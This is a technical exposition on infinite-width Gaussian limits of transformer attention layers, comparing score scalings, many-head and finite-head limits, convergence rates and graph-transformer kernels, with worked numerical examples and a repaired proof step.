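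| p_ij = (q_i · k_j)/n | Average | The constant E[Z(q_i) Z(k_j)] = 0 |
| A_ij = softmax of p_i1, …, p_is | Function of averages | The constant 1/s |
| o_i = A_i1 v_1 + … + A_is v_s | Function with parameters A_ij | Gaussian, the mean of Z(v_1), …, Z(v_s) |

Scores scaled by 1/n are averages over coordinates, which the new instruction computes. Once the scores are constants, the attention weights are also constants, and the layer computes a fixed linear combination of the values.

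Multiplying the attention outputs o_i by an output matrix W^O violates the condition on linear dependence. In the limit all the outputs are the same vector, but at finite width the scores differ slightly from zero, so the tokens have slightly different attention weights and outputs. The theorem for Netsor⁺ therefore does not cover the program as it stands. The limit is still correct for continuous functions. With the attention outputs held fixed, the coordinates of W^O o_1 − W^O o_2 have variance σ_O² |o_1 − o_2|²/n, which tends to zero. Adding x_i to the output before the next product, as transformers do, usually keeps the tokens' vectors distinct.

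The transformer that Yang worked out in full avoids the problem in this way and also uses one matrix for queries, keys and values. The scores then converge to the similarities of the keys, which need not be zero. Suppose two tokens have keys with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The second token's scores converge to 0.5 and 1, so it gives weight 0.38 to the first token and 0.62 to itself. The coordinates of its attention output have variance

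0.38² + 0.62² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.38 × 0.62 ≈ 0.765.

This transformer has a single head and no information about token positions. Yang simulated it at widths from 32 to 8,192, with 100 random networks at each width. The distance between its covariances and the limit shrank roughly like 1/√n.

### Why standard scores do not fit

Standard attention divides q_i · k_j by √n, so each score is √n times the average of the n coordinate products. The master theorem cannot evaluate this quantity. For independent queries and keys, the theorem shows only that the average tends to zero, which does not determine the limit of √n times the average.

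Netsor allows division by √n in a program's outputs only because no later line uses them. Attention does use its scores again, and this affects the next matrix product, y_i = W^O o_i. Conditional on everything computed before it, the coordinates of y_1 are independent Gaussians with variance σ_O² (o_1 · o_1)/n. The master theorem requires this variance to converge to a constant.

For two tokens with K_11 = K_22 = 1 and K_12 = 0.5, let A be the first token's attention weight on itself and set all variance constants to 1. As the width grows, the variance approaches

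A² + (1 − A)² + A(1 − A) = 1 − A(1 − A).

The variance of Z(y_1) is 0.75 if the two weights are equal and 0.895 if they are 0.88 and 0.12. With 1/√n scaling, A stays random at any width, so no single number can serve as this variance, and the rule for matrix products can't be applied. Sakai and colleagues extended the master theorem to this case by keeping the limiting scores as random variables alongside the vectors.

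### How fast programs converge

The master theorem gives no rate of convergence. Agazzi and colleagues proved one for programs whose functions have bounded slope. They measure the difference between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance of order p,

𝒲_p(X, Y) = min (E|X − Y|^p)^(1/p),

where the minimum runs over all ways of drawing X and Y together with their given distributions. Let X contain all the vectors in a program at finite width, each divided by the square root of its dimension, and let Y contain their limits. Then for every p ≥ 1,

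𝒲_p(X, Y) ≤ c (1/√m_1 + … + 1/√m_k),

where m_1, …, m_k are the program's hidden widths. A hidden width is the dimension of a vector that one matrix product creates and a later one sums over. The constant c depends on p and the program but not on the widths.

For a network with hidden widths 512, 512 and 64, the sum is 0.21, and the narrow layer contributes more than half of it. Making every layer four times as wide halves the bound.

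The proof runs the finite program and its limit side by side, with the same fresh noise for both in every matrix product. A function of bounded slope enlarges the accumulated difference between them by at most a constant factor. In a matrix product, the two versions differ in the known part and in the size of the noise, which both depend smoothly on averages such as (h · h′)/m. These averages are within about 1/√m of their limits.

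The dependence is smooth only if the vectors that a matrix has multiplied are linearly independent in the limit. Otherwise the projection onto them can jump. For basic programs, Agazzi and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting the program. If a product is a linear combination of earlier products in the limit, it is the same combination at finite width, so a linear function of those earlier products can replace it.

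### Rates for attention

To cover attention, Agazzi and colleagues add averages of the form (h · h′)/n and functions of them, but not the more general averages of Netsor⁺, which would require control of higher moments. Functions with parameters must satisfy

|φ(x; s) − φ(y; t)| ≤ C(1 + |s| + |t|) |x − y| + C(1 + |x| + |y|) |s − t|.

The weighted sum of values in attention satisfies this weaker condition with C = 1, although its slope is unbounded as a function of weights and values together because it multiplies the two. The error is again of order 1/√m, summed over the hidden widths.

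Attention scores sum over the coordinates of queries and keys, so the head dimension now counts as a hidden width. It can easily dominate the bound. In a model with GPT-3's dimensions and 1/n scaling, a head dimension of 128 would contribute 0.088 to the sum, compared with 0.009 from the width of 12,288.

The extended theorem assumes that the limits of all matrix products are jointly non-degenerate, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Rewriting the program no longer helps, because a combination that is exact in the limit may hold only approximately at finite width, where the scores still fluctuate. This happens when an output matrix follows the head with independent queries and keys, so the theorem gives no rate for that program. The paper's example stops at the attention output, before an output matrix is applied.

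None of their experiments includes attention. At each width, they compared the output distribution of 5,000 random networks with the limit, then fitted a power of the width to the distance between the two.

| Architecture | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer | −0.72 |
| Deep fully connected network | −0.92 |
| Residual network | −0.80 |
| Recurrent network over five steps | −0.58 |

All four distances shrink faster than 1/√n. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives an upper bound and covers all of a program's vectors together. For the outputs of fully connected networks, earlier work proved an error of order 1/n under non-degeneracy conditions. Random fluctuations of order 1/√n in a Gaussian's variance largely cancel when averaged.

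The fitted exponents are hard to interpret more closely, because a sample of 5,000 networks has a sampling error of roughly 1/√5,000. Agazzi and colleagues estimate that this error dominates beyond a width of about 70. The sample size was the same at every width, so the error does not shrink as the networks widen and should pull the exponents towards zero, rather than towards −1/2 as Agazzi and colleagues expect. The true rates may therefore be faster than the table suggests.

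The proof uses a law of large numbers to bound the difference between each average and a constant. This fails for the scores under 1/√n scaling, because their limits are Gaussian rather than constant. Agazzi and colleagues remark that a convergence rate for these scores would require a central limit theorem with an explicit error.

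## Two routes to a Gaussian attention output: smaller scores or many heads

With standard scaling, the attention weights stay random however wide the layer is. All coordinates of a head's output share these weights, so the output is not Gaussian even in the infinite-width limit. Yang obtained a Gaussian limit by dividing the dot products by n instead of √n, which makes the attention weights converge to constants. Hron and colleagues kept √n and let the number of heads grow, so that the randomness of individual heads averages out.

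### Constant attention weights

Take two texts, which may be the same one, and let K_ij be the limiting similarity between token i of the first and token j of the second. Let c_ai be the constant weight that token a of the first text gives to token i under 1/n scaling, and c′_bj the corresponding weight in the second text. The output of token a is then a fixed combination of values,

o_a = c_a1 v_1 + … + c_as v_s.

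Matching coordinates of the values are jointly Gaussian with covariance σ_V² K_ij, so the outputs are jointly Gaussian too, with kernel

σ_V² Σ_ij c_ai c′_bj K_ij.

An output matrix multiplies this by its own variance constant. From here on, all variance constants equal 1 unless a formula shows them.

With independent query and key matrices, all weights are equal in the limit. For texts of s and s′ tokens, the kernel is

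(1/(s s′)) Σ_ij K_ij.

It has the same value for every a and b. Hron and colleagues point out that this is the kernel of global average pooling, an operation used in image networks that replaces the values at all positions with their mean.

Language models usually apply a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Token a then averages the first a values. If the tokens are uncorrelated and K_ii = 1, the output of token a has variance 1/a, and its correlation with the output of a later token b is √(a/b), which is 0.5 for tokens 1 and 4. The outputs now differ from token to token, but the attention weights still depend only on position.

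### One matrix for queries and keys

The simplest remedy that Hron and colleagues consider is to use the same matrix for queries and keys. With variance constant σ² for that matrix, the scores converge to σ² K_ai, and the attention weights to

c_ai = exp(σ² K_ai) / (exp(σ² K_a1) + … + exp(σ² K_as)),

where the similarities are those within one text. Putting these weights into the general formula gives a kernel that needs no further averaging. Tokens now give more weight to tokens that resemble them.

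Hron and colleagues expect each token to give itself a large weight, but this depends on σ² and the length of the text. Among s uncorrelated tokens with K_ii = 1, a token's weight on itself is

exp(σ²) / (exp(σ²) + s − 1).

When σ² = 1, a token's attention weight on itself is 0.73 with two tokens and 0.027 with a hundred. With a hundred tokens, this weight reaches one half when σ² = log 99, or about 4.6.

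Position can also enter the similarities. Transformers commonly add a position vector to each token or append one to it. If these vectors are random, with covariance R_ij between positions i and j, the layer's kernel uses

α K_ij + (1 − α) R_ij

in place of K_ij, where α between 0 and 1 sets the share of content. Hron and colleagues let R_ij shrink with the squared distance between the two positions. Tokens then favour their neighbours even if their contents are uncorrelated.

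### Why fixed weights cannot reproduce a convolution

A convolutional layer computes its output at position a from a window of d_f nearby positions. Write a_k for the kth position in that window. Each place in the window has its own random weight matrix, so terms from different places are uncorrelated, and the kernel is

(1/d_f) (K_(a_1 b_1) + … + K_(a_m b_m)), with m = d_f.

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi showed in 2020 that an attention layer with enough heads can express any convolutional layer. In the infinite-width limit with 1/n scaling, an attention layer lacks this ability at initialization. Hron and colleagues proved that no fixed attention weights reproduce the convolutional kernel for every possible K.

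The proof needs only the variance of one output. Suppose the window consists of positions 1 and 2, so that the convolution gives (K_11 + K_22)/2. Fixed attention weights c_1, c_2, … give

c_1² K_11 + c_2² K_22 + 2 c_1 c_2 K_12 + terms with other tokens.

The two kernels must agree whenever the tokens are uncorrelated, which requires c_1² = c_2² = 1/2 and all other weights to be zero. But the attention kernel then contains an extra term, K_12 or −K_12, so the kernels differ whenever tokens 1 and 2 are correlated. Larger windows lead to the same contradiction. Softmax weights cannot meet even the first condition, because they are positive and sum to one, whereas two weights of 1/√2 sum to 1.41.

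The result assumes that all heads have the same limiting weights, as they do when they share an initialization and the scores become constants. One could get the convolutional kernel by using one head for each position in the window and fixing different weights in each head.

### Many heads with random weights

The second route keeps independent query and key matrices and 1/√n scaling. The theorem of Hron and colleagues makes the following assumptions.

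- All weights are independent Gaussians. The output weights have variance σ_O²/(H d_h), so that the sum over H heads keeps a stable size.
- The layer below has exchangeable coordinates that converge to independent Gaussian processes.
- The nonlinearity grows at most linearly, although the proof works for any continuous function with a polynomial bound.
- The width, the head dimension and the number of heads all go to infinity, at any relative speed.

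For any countable set of texts, the coordinates of the layer's output then converge to independent Gaussian processes with kernel

σ_O² σ_V² Σ_ij K_ij E[A_ai A′_bj].

Here A and A′ are the attention weights that one head computes for the two texts, and the expectation is over that head's limiting Gaussian scores. The formula is the same as for constant weights, except that an expected product replaces the product of two constants.

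To see why the output becomes Gaussian, hold everything fixed except the output matrices. Each coordinate of y_a is then Gaussian, and as the width and head dimension grow, its variance approaches

(V_1 + … + V_H)/H,

where V_h is the sum of A_ai A_aj K_ij over i and j, computed with the attention weights of head h. Every head adds an independent draw of the attention weights, so by the law of large numbers the average approaches a constant as H grows.

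For two uncorrelated tokens with K_11 = K_22 = 1, V_h is A² + (1 − A)², where A is one of the two weights. V_h has mean 0.637 and standard deviation 0.127. Averaging over 8 heads reduces the standard deviation to 0.045, and over 96 heads to 0.013.

### The proof with heads as terms

By the Cramér–Wold device, it suffices to study fixed combinations of output coordinates. Hron and colleagues write such a combination as

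(1/√H) (γ_1 + … + γ_H),

where γ_h collects everything that comes from head h, multiplied by √H. In the proof for fully connected networks, the terms of the sum belonged to single units. Here each term belongs to a whole head.

Given the tokens, the heads are independent and identically distributed, so the terms are exchangeable. To get an infinite sequence, the proof adds infinitely many heads that only wider networks use. The terms are uncorrelated because each head has its own output matrix, whose entries have mean zero.

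The condition on the squares, which single coordinates violate, holds across heads. For two heads, E[γ_1² γ_2²] depends on both heads' attention weights and the token similarities. In the limit, the weights of different heads become independent and the similarities become constants, so the expectation converges to the product of the two variances. Moment bounds justify this step and control the third moment, as in the proof for fully connected networks.

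In this proof the head dimension grows, which makes the scores Gaussian. The output becomes Gaussian even if the head dimension stays fixed, because the heads are still independent given the tokens. The only change is that the expectation in the kernel must use the exact distribution of scores at that head dimension. Larger models often have more heads of a similar size, so keeping the head dimension fixed is closer to practice.

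Hron and colleagues found that the output of 100 heads looked Gaussian in the same simulation where a single head's output did not. They also estimated kernels on small images from finite networks with two attention layers, in which the number of heads was about the square root of the number of channels. The estimates approached the predicted kernel with larger networks and more random draws.

Random attention weights also make a convolutional kernel possible. Suppose each head draws a number k between 1 and d_f at random, and every token puts all its attention weight on the kth position in its window. Then E[A_ai A′_bj] is 1/d_f if i and j occupy the same place in the windows of a and b, and zero otherwise, which yields the convolutional kernel. Hron and colleagues use this construction to show that some distribution of scores produces a convolution, but the construction requires infinite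 scores coordinated across tokens. Standard initialization gives finite Gaussian scores, so an ordinary attention layer does not start out as a convolution under either scaling.

### Replacing softmax by the identity

The expectation E[A_ai A′_bj] has no closed form for softmax. To compare with finite networks, Hron and colleagues estimated it from 2,048 random draws. For most other purposes, they replaced softmax with a function that acts on each score separately, either max(0, u) or the identity. In their tests with finite image networks, both replacements were also more accurate than softmax.

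With the identity, the attention weights are the scores themselves. They can be negative and need not sum to one. With all variance constants equal to 1, their covariance is E[p_ai p′_bj] = K_ab K_ij, so the kernel becomes

Σ_ij K_ij · K_ab K_ij = K_ab Σ_ij K_ij².

Within one text, the layer multiplies all covariances by the same factor, so the correlations between tokens don't change. If K_ii = 1, this factor lies between s, for uncorrelated tokens, and s², for identical ones. Layer normalization removes this factor.

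Hron and colleagues remark that the factor disappears after layer normalization, but this is true only within a text. Between two texts x and x′, a factor remains:

Σ_ij K_ij(x, x′)² / √(Σ_ij K_ij(x, x)² · Σ_ij K_ij(x′, x′)²).

This factor is at most 1, and it equals 1 for identical texts. Suppose two texts have two tokens each and share one of them, and that different tokens are uncorrelated. The factor is then 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5, so the shared token's outputs in the two texts have correlation 0.5, although its inputs are identical. Context therefore affects the kernel only through a single number for each pair of texts.

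### Two uncorrelated tokens

The table compares the limits for a text of two tokens that are uncorrelated and have variance K_11 = K_22 = 1 before the layer.

| Limit | Variance of each output | Covariance of the two outputs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n scaling, independent matrices | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/n scaling, equal matrices | 0.607 | 0.393 | 0.648 |
| 1/√n scaling, many heads, softmax | 0.637 | 0.5 | 0.785 |
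| 1/√n scaling, many heads, identity | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, both tokens receive the average of the two values, so their outputs are identical. In the second row, each token gives weight 0.731 to itself and 0.269 to the other, and the variance is 0.731² + 0.269².

For the third row, the difference between a token's two scores is Gaussian with variance 2. Averaging A² + (1 − A)² numerically over this distribution gives an output variance of 0.637. The two tokens' attention weights are independent because the tokens are uncorrelated, and each weight has mean 1/2, so the covariance between the outputs is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. This covariance is the same as under plain averaging, but each output's variance is 0.137 higher.

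This additional variance arises because each head randomly puts more weight on some tokens than on others. The limiting scores have mean zero however similar the tokens are, and here a token's average weight on itself is one half. Of the three softmax limits, only the one with equal matrices systematically puts more weight on similar tokens.

### How well each limit describes real attention

The main argument for 1/n scaling is that it is easy to use. It works with a single head, fits into ordinary tensor programs and gives an explicit kernel with softmax. Yang also notes that 1/√n scaling makes sense only if the products of query and key coordinates average to zero. Otherwise the scores diverge, as they do when the query and key matrices are equal. 1/n scaling is therefore also useful in training, where queries and keys become correlated.

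The 1/n scaling describes a standard transformer at initialization poorly. Sakai and colleagues object that a layer whose scores all vanish behaves as if it did not compare queries with keys. Setting the query and key matrices equal restores the comparison, but it also forces p_ij = p_ji. Any two tokens then give each other the same score, which is not generally true in a standard layer.

The many-head limit keeps the standard scaling and independent matrices. Sakai and colleagues object that practical models have only 1 to 128 heads, far fewer than their width, and that a layer with finitely many heads differs significantly from the limit. The number of heads relative to the width matters less than how far the average of V_1, …, V_H is from its mean, because the theorem allows the number of heads to grow arbitrarily slowly. In the two-token example, the standard deviation of this average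 is 20% of the mean for one head, 7% for 8 heads and 2% for 96.

The covariance of the output does not depend on the number of heads. Each head contributes the same expected amount, and the output weights divide the sum by H, so for one layer with given token similarities the many-head kernel is correct even for a single head. Using finitely many heads causes errors in the shape of the distribution and in the dependence between coordinates, which all share the same random variance. These errors affect the covariances of later layers once a nonlinearity is applied to the output.

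### Attention on graphs

Ayday and colleagues extended the many-head limit to graph transformers in March 2026. These networks treat each node of a graph, such as a paper in a citation network, as a token. Their paper covers three architectures with independent Gaussian weights.

In a graph attention network (GAT), a node attends only to its neighbours, and its score for a neighbour is a random linear function of the two nodes' vectors. The score of node a for node i and that of node b for node j therefore have covariance K_ab + K_ij, a sum instead of the usual product. Graphormer uses standard scores between all nodes, appends position vectors, and adds a random bias to each score that depends on how the two nodes are related, for example on their distance in the graph. Pairs with the same relation share a bias, which increases the covariance of their scores. In both cases the kernel of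 the output again has the form Σ_ij K_ij E[A_ai A_bj].

Specformer applies attention to the eigenvalues of a graph's Laplacian, a matrix that encodes the graph's edges. This produces a random factor λ_i for each eigenvector. In the eigenvector basis, entry (i, j) of the kernel is multiplied by E[λ_i λ_j].

The older graph convolutional networks (GCNs) average over neighbours with fixed weights. Their kernel has the same form as the kernel of attention with constant weights, and infinite width alone is enough to make their outputs Gaussian. In histograms from Ayday and colleagues, the outputs of GAT and Graphormer looked Gaussian only when both the width and the number of heads were large.

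The paper uses these kernels to study oversmoothing, the tendency of nodes to become indistinguishable in deep graph networks. Its test case is a graph with two equal communities, where nodes are linked with probability p within a community and q across communities. If x is the kernel value for nodes in the same community and y is the value for nodes in different communities, each GCN layer multiplies the ratio r = (x − y)/(x + y) by ((p − q)/(p + q))², so the difference between the communities disappears with depth.

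For GAT, the calculation replaces softmax by the identity and leaves out the nonlinearity. Applying the resulting kernel once changes r to

The expression is F r / (1 + C r²), where F = 2(p² − pq + q²)/(p + q)² and C = (p² + q²)/(p + q)².

Ayday and colleagues conclude that the communities stay distinct if F is at least 1, which they describe as p/q being bounded away from 1. The condition is stricter, because F exceeds 1 only if one probability is more than 2 + √3 (about 3.73) times the other. At a ratio of 3, F is 0.875 and r tends to zero. At a ratio of 5, r settles at 0.48, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.35 between nodes of different communities. The paper's closed formula for deep layers omits the denominator, so it would let r grow beyond 1.

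Graphormer with the same simplification and no bias has the identity kernel, which is K_ab times a number that is the same for all pairs of nodes. Attention then leaves the correlations between nodes unchanged, and only the position vectors alter them. Every layer mixes in the covariance R of the position vectors, so the kernel converges to R after rescaling. It therefore preserves the community structure if R contains it. In the experiments, Gaussian processes with the Graphormer kernel became more accurate with depth when the position vectors came from eigenvectors of the Laplacian, which carry information about communities.

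## The limit with finitely many heads: Gaussian only given the scores

Standard transformers divide attention scores by the square root of the head dimension and have a modest, fixed number of heads. Sakai and colleagues found the infinite-width limit for this setup, without scaling the scores by 1/n or letting the number of heads grow. In the limit, each head averages Gaussian values using random attention weights. These weights are computed from Gaussian scores that are independent of the values. The output is therefore Gaussian given the scores, and its overall distribution is a scale mixture of Gaussians.

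### The theorem

The result, which Sakai and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, extends the master theorem to functions of both coordinates and scores. Take a Netsor program with head dimension n, and let g_1, …, g_m be vectors that it computes by matrix products. Some of them are queries and keys, whose dot products divided by √n are the scores p_1, …, p_r. One text with H heads has r = Hs² scores. A new vector h may combine vectors and scores coordinate by coordinate:

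h_α = φ(g_1α, …, g_mα, p_1, …, p_r).

Each coordinate of h uses its own entries of g_1, …, g_m, but all coordinates use the same scores.

Write p°_1, …, p°_r for the limiting scores, which are jointly Gaussian and independent of the limits Z(g_1), …, Z(g_m). Then for every bounded pseudo-Lipschitz function ψ,

(1/n) Σ_α ψ(h_α) → E[ψ(Z(h)) | p°_1, …, p°_r] in distribution,

where Z(h) = φ(Z(g_1), …, Z(g_m), p°_1, …, p°_r). The same holds for functions of several such vectors.

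In the ordinary master theorem, the average over coordinates converges to a constant. Here the right-hand side is random, because the expectation averages over the coordinates but not over the scores. Two networks with different random weights therefore have different averages, however wide they are.

The theorem requires φ to be pseudo-Lipschitz and the weights to be independent Gaussians. It also requires that the matrices that produce queries and keys produce no other vectors in the program. The proof assumes bounded tokens as well.

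As a corollary, each coordinate h_α converges in distribution to Z(h). Relabelling the coordinates does not change the distribution of the program, so all coordinates of h have the same distribution. E[ψ(h_α)] therefore equals the expected value of the average of ψ over the coordinates of h, which tends to E[ψ(Z(h))] by the theorem.

### The distribution of the output

To apply the corollary to attention, let the output matrix act on the values before the attention weights mix them. Matrix multiplication is linear, so the order makes no difference. With u_j^(a) = W^(O,a) v_j^(a) for token j and head a, the output is

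y_i = (1/√H) Σ_a Σ_j A_ij^(a) u_j^(a).

The factor 1/√H keeps the output at a stable size for any number of heads. The rearrangement lets W^O multiply each v_j, whose squared length divided by n converges to a constant. Without it, W^O would multiply the mixed vector o_i, whose squared length stays random, and the rule for matrix products would not apply.

The output is now a function of coordinates and scores, as the corollary requires, so

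Z(y_i) = (1/√H) Σ_a Σ_j A_ij^(a) Z(u_j^(a)),

with attention weights computed from the limiting scores. Within a head, the projected values Z(u_j) are jointly Gaussian with covariance σ_O² σ_V² K_jj′. Different heads have independent values and independent scores, and all the values are independent of all the scores. To simulate the limit, one can draw a table of Gaussian scores for each head, apply softmax and average a fresh set of Gaussian values.

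Once the scores are fixed, Z(y_i) is a sum of Gaussians with fixed coefficients. It is therefore Gaussian with mean zero and variance

V̄ = (V_1 + … + V_H)/H, with V_a = σ_O² σ_V² Σ_jj′ A_ij^(a) A_ij′^(a) K_jj′.

For the covariance between the outputs of tokens i and i′, one replaces A_ij′ by A_i′j′. Averaging over the scores gives the characteristic function of one output,

E[cos(t Z(y_i))] = E[exp(−t² V̄/2)].

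This is the characteristic function of a Gaussian only if V̄ is constant. V̄ is constant if the text has a single token or if all its tokens are identical, because averaging equal values gives the same result for any attention weights.

Sakai and colleagues describe the limit as heavy-tailed, and its tails are heavier than those of a Gaussian with the same variance. But attention weights are positive and sum to one, so V_a never exceeds σ_O² σ_V² times the largest K_jj in the text. Large outputs are therefore never more likely than under a Gaussian whose variance equals this bound, and all moments are finite. A distribution that is heavy-tailed in the stricter sense, such as the Cauchy, has infinite moments.

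### Uncorrelated but dependent coordinates

The corollary concerns one coordinate at a time, but the theorem also determines how two coordinates vary together. Let M be the average of ψ(y_α) over the coordinates of one token's output. Squaring M gives n terms in which the two coordinates coincide and n(n − 1) terms in which they differ, so

E[M²] = (1/n) E[ψ(y_1)²] + (1 − 1/n) E[ψ(y_1) ψ(y_2)],

where y_1 and y_2 are now two coordinates of the same output. The first term vanishes as n grows. By the theorem, the left-hand side converges to the expected square of E[ψ(Z(y)) | p°], so E[ψ(y_1) ψ(y_2)] has the same limit. This is the value for two variables that share the scores and are otherwise independent. Applying the identity to ψ_1, ψ_2 and their sum extends it to two different functions.

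In the limit, the coordinates are independent Gaussians given V̄, so the random distribution F in de Finetti's theorem is a Gaussian with variance V̄. Any two coordinates are uncorrelated because each has mean zero whatever the scores are, but their squares have covariance Var(V̄).

The dependence between any two output coordinates is weak. With one head, two uncorrelated tokens with K_11 = K_22 = 1 and all variance constants equal to 1, the squares of two coordinates have correlation 0.019. But all n coordinates share the same V̄, so the effect does not average out. The mean squared coordinate (y · y)/n converges in distribution to V̄, whose standard deviation in this example is 20% of its mean. If the coordinates were independent Gaussians, this ratio would be 4.4% at width 1,024 and would tend to zero as the width grows. The length of a single output vector therefore carries much more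 information about the shared attention weights than any one coordinate does.

### Freezing the scores

The proof compares a network's actual scores with constants. Let a be a fixed list of r numbers, and define

M_n(a) = (1/n) Σ_α ψ(g_1α, …, g_mα, a) and M(a) = E[ψ(Z(g_1), …, Z(g_m), a)].

Here ψ already includes φ, which is possible because a composition of pseudo-Lipschitz functions is pseudo-Lipschitz. The theorem is that M_n(p) converges in distribution to M(p°).

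When the scores are fixed at a, the average M_n(a) involves only the coordinates of ordinary program vectors, so the master theorem gives M_n(a) → M(a) with probability one. The vector p converges in distribution to the Gaussian vector p°, and M is continuous, so M(p) converges in distribution to M(p°). Because p° is independent of the Z(g), M(p°) equals the conditional expectation in the theorem.

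We still need to show that M_n(p) − M(p) tends to zero. The result for frozen scores does not directly imply this, because the actual scores come from the same queries and keys as the vectors in the average, so they might lie where M_n and M differ most.

### Two gaps in the published proof

Sakai and colleagues handle this step by restricting the scores to a large bounded, closed set 𝒦, which contains them with probability close to one. They then bound the error by the largest value over 𝒦 of

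|E[f(M_n(a))] − f(M(a))|,

where f is a bounded test function, and use a lemma to conclude that this largest value tends to zero. The argument is the same in the conference paper and in the revision of January 2026, and it has two gaps.

Contrary to the lemma, continuous functions that converge to zero at every point of a bounded, closed set need not converge uniformly. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, let f_n be a triangular bump of height 1, centred at 1/n and reaching zero at 0 and 2/n. At any fixed point, f_n is zero for all large enough n, but its maximum is always 1. The proof covers the set with small balls on which f_n hardly changes, and uses the same finite collection of balls for all n. But the balls must shrink as the bumps narrow, so no finite collection works for every n.

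The second gap is that the bound fixes the scores at a, takes the expectation over networks, and then maximises over a, whereas the actual scores vary with the network. Suppose the bump has width 2/n and is centred at a random point U, uniform between 0 and 1. Its expected height at any fixed a is at most 1/n, so the maximum expected height tends to zero. But if the score equals U, the height at the score is always 1. A valid bound has to take the maximum over a separately for each network, before taking the expectation.

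### A uniform law of large numbers

Both examples need bumps that become ever steeper, and the assumptions of the theorem already exclude these. If ψ is pseudo-Lipschitz of order d ≥ 2, there is a constant C, depending on ψ and 𝒦, such that for all a and b in 𝒦

|ψ(g, a) − ψ(g, b)| ≤ C |a − b| (1 + |g|^(d−1)),

where g stands for the list g_1α, …, g_mα. Averaging over coordinates gives

|M_n(a) − M_n(b)| ≤ C L_n |a − b|, with L_n = (1/n) Σ_α (1 + |g_α|^(d−1)).

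The function in L_n is pseudo-Lipschitz, so by the master theorem L_n converges with probability one to a finite constant L. The slopes of the functions M_n on 𝒦 therefore stay bounded as the network widens, so the M_n are equicontinuous there. The limit M satisfies the same inequality with L in place of L_n.

Now choose finitely many points of 𝒦 such that every point of 𝒦 lies within a distance δ of one of them. The largest difference between M_n and M on 𝒦 is at most their largest difference at the chosen points plus C(L_n + L)δ. The first part tends to zero with probability one, because the master theorem applies at each of finitely many points. The second tends to 2CLδ, which one can make as small as desired by choosing δ. Hence

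max over a in 𝒦 of |M_n(a) − M(a)| → 0 with probability one.

This bound holds for each network separately, so it applies at a = p no matter how the scores depend on the other vectors. Since p lies in 𝒦 with probability close to one, M_n(p) − M(p) tends to zero in probability. The theorem and its corollary are therefore correct as stated.

The repaired argument also does not require ψ to be bounded, so it applies to ψ(y) = y² and shows that the mean squared coordinate converges to V̄.

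### How far the output is from Gaussian

Excess kurtosis measures the departure of a single coordinate. A Gaussian with variance V̄ has fourth moment 3V̄², so Z(y_i) has variance E[V̄] and fourth moment 3E[V̄²]. Its excess kurtosis is

3 E[V̄²]/(E[V̄])² − 3 = 3 Var(V̄)/(E[V̄])².

If the heads are independent and have the same variance constants, V̄ is an average of H independent copies of V. Its mean is E[V] and its variance is Var(V)/H, so the excess kurtosis becomes

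3 Var(V) / (H (E[V])²).

It falls in proportion to 1/H.

For two tokens with K_11 = K_22 = 1 and K_12 = c, V equals 1 − 2(1 − c)A(1 − A), where A is one of the two attention weights. The difference between the scores has variance 2(1 − c). The table gives numerical values for this case and for longer texts of uncorrelated tokens, with all variance constants equal to 1.

| Text | Mean of V | Standard deviation of V | Excess kurtosis, 1 head | 2 heads | 8 heads |
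|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens, correlation 0.5 | 0.793 | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 tokens, uncorrelated | 0.637 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| 4 tokens, uncorrelated | 0.392 | 0.112 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.030 |
| 8 tokens, uncorrelated | 0.232 | 0.080 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.044 |

With one head and two uncorrelated tokens, about 0.35% of outputs lie more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian. With eight heads, the difference is hard to see in a histogram. The difference is even smaller when the tokens are similar, because their scores differ less and mixing similar values in different proportions hardly changes the variance of the output.

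The excess kurtosis rises at first as texts get longer, because V can vary over a wider range. For s uncorrelated tokens, V lies between 1/s, when the attention weights are equal, and 1, when one token receives all the attention. In very long texts the excess kurtosis falls again, because V then depends on averages over many scores.

The kurtosis of a single coordinate can miss dependence between tokens. Suppose there are two uncorrelated tokens and σ_Q σ_K is so large that each puts practically all its weight on one token. Then V is 1 whatever the scores are, and each output is almost exactly a standard Gaussian. But the two tokens' attention weights are independent, so half the time both tokens attend to the same one. With one head, their outputs are then practically equal in every coordinate. A jointly Gaussian pair cannot be equal half the time and different otherwise, so the outputs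 are not jointly Gaussian.

### The simulations

Sakai and colleagues tested the output distribution with two heads, four tokens and widths of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. They drew 50,000 random networks at each width and estimated the density of the first coordinate of the first token's output. They compared this with a density estimated from draws of the theoretical limit, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions agree. The logarithm of the divergence, averaged over ten repetitions, fell steadily as width increased.

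The tokens are uncorrelated in the limit, which gives the output an excess kurtosis of about 0.12. Not all of the convergence in this test has to do with attention. The tokens vary in length at finite width, and the value matrix adds to this variation, so a coordinate of a single projected value has an excess kurtosis of

3(1 + 2/n)³ − 3.

This is 1.27 at width 16, 0.29 at 64, 0.07 at 256 and 0.02 at 1,024. At widths 16 and 64 it is larger than the 0.12 due to random attention weights, and it would be present even if those weights were constant. The divergence probably falls mainly because the values become Gaussian.

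The divergence is also insensitive to the difference between the mixture and a Gaussian. For a symmetric distribution close to a Gaussian of the same variance, the divergence is roughly the squared excess kurtosis divided by 48. Here that is about 0.0003, so a simulation that agrees with the limit to within this amount agrees about equally well with a Gaussian. Estimating the excess kurtosis directly would distinguish them better, since its expected value is 0.12 and the standard error with 50,000 draws is about 0.02.

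The two distributions are easier to tell apart when the number of heads varies. Sakai and colleagues simulated layers of width 256 with 1 head, where the limiting excess kurtosis is 0.24, and with 256 heads, where it is 0.001. Both simulated densities closely matched their limits, and the one for 256 heads was also close to the Gaussian limit of Hron and colleagues. The theorem keeps the number of heads fixed as the width grows, so it does not imply the close match at 256 heads, where the number of heads equals the width.

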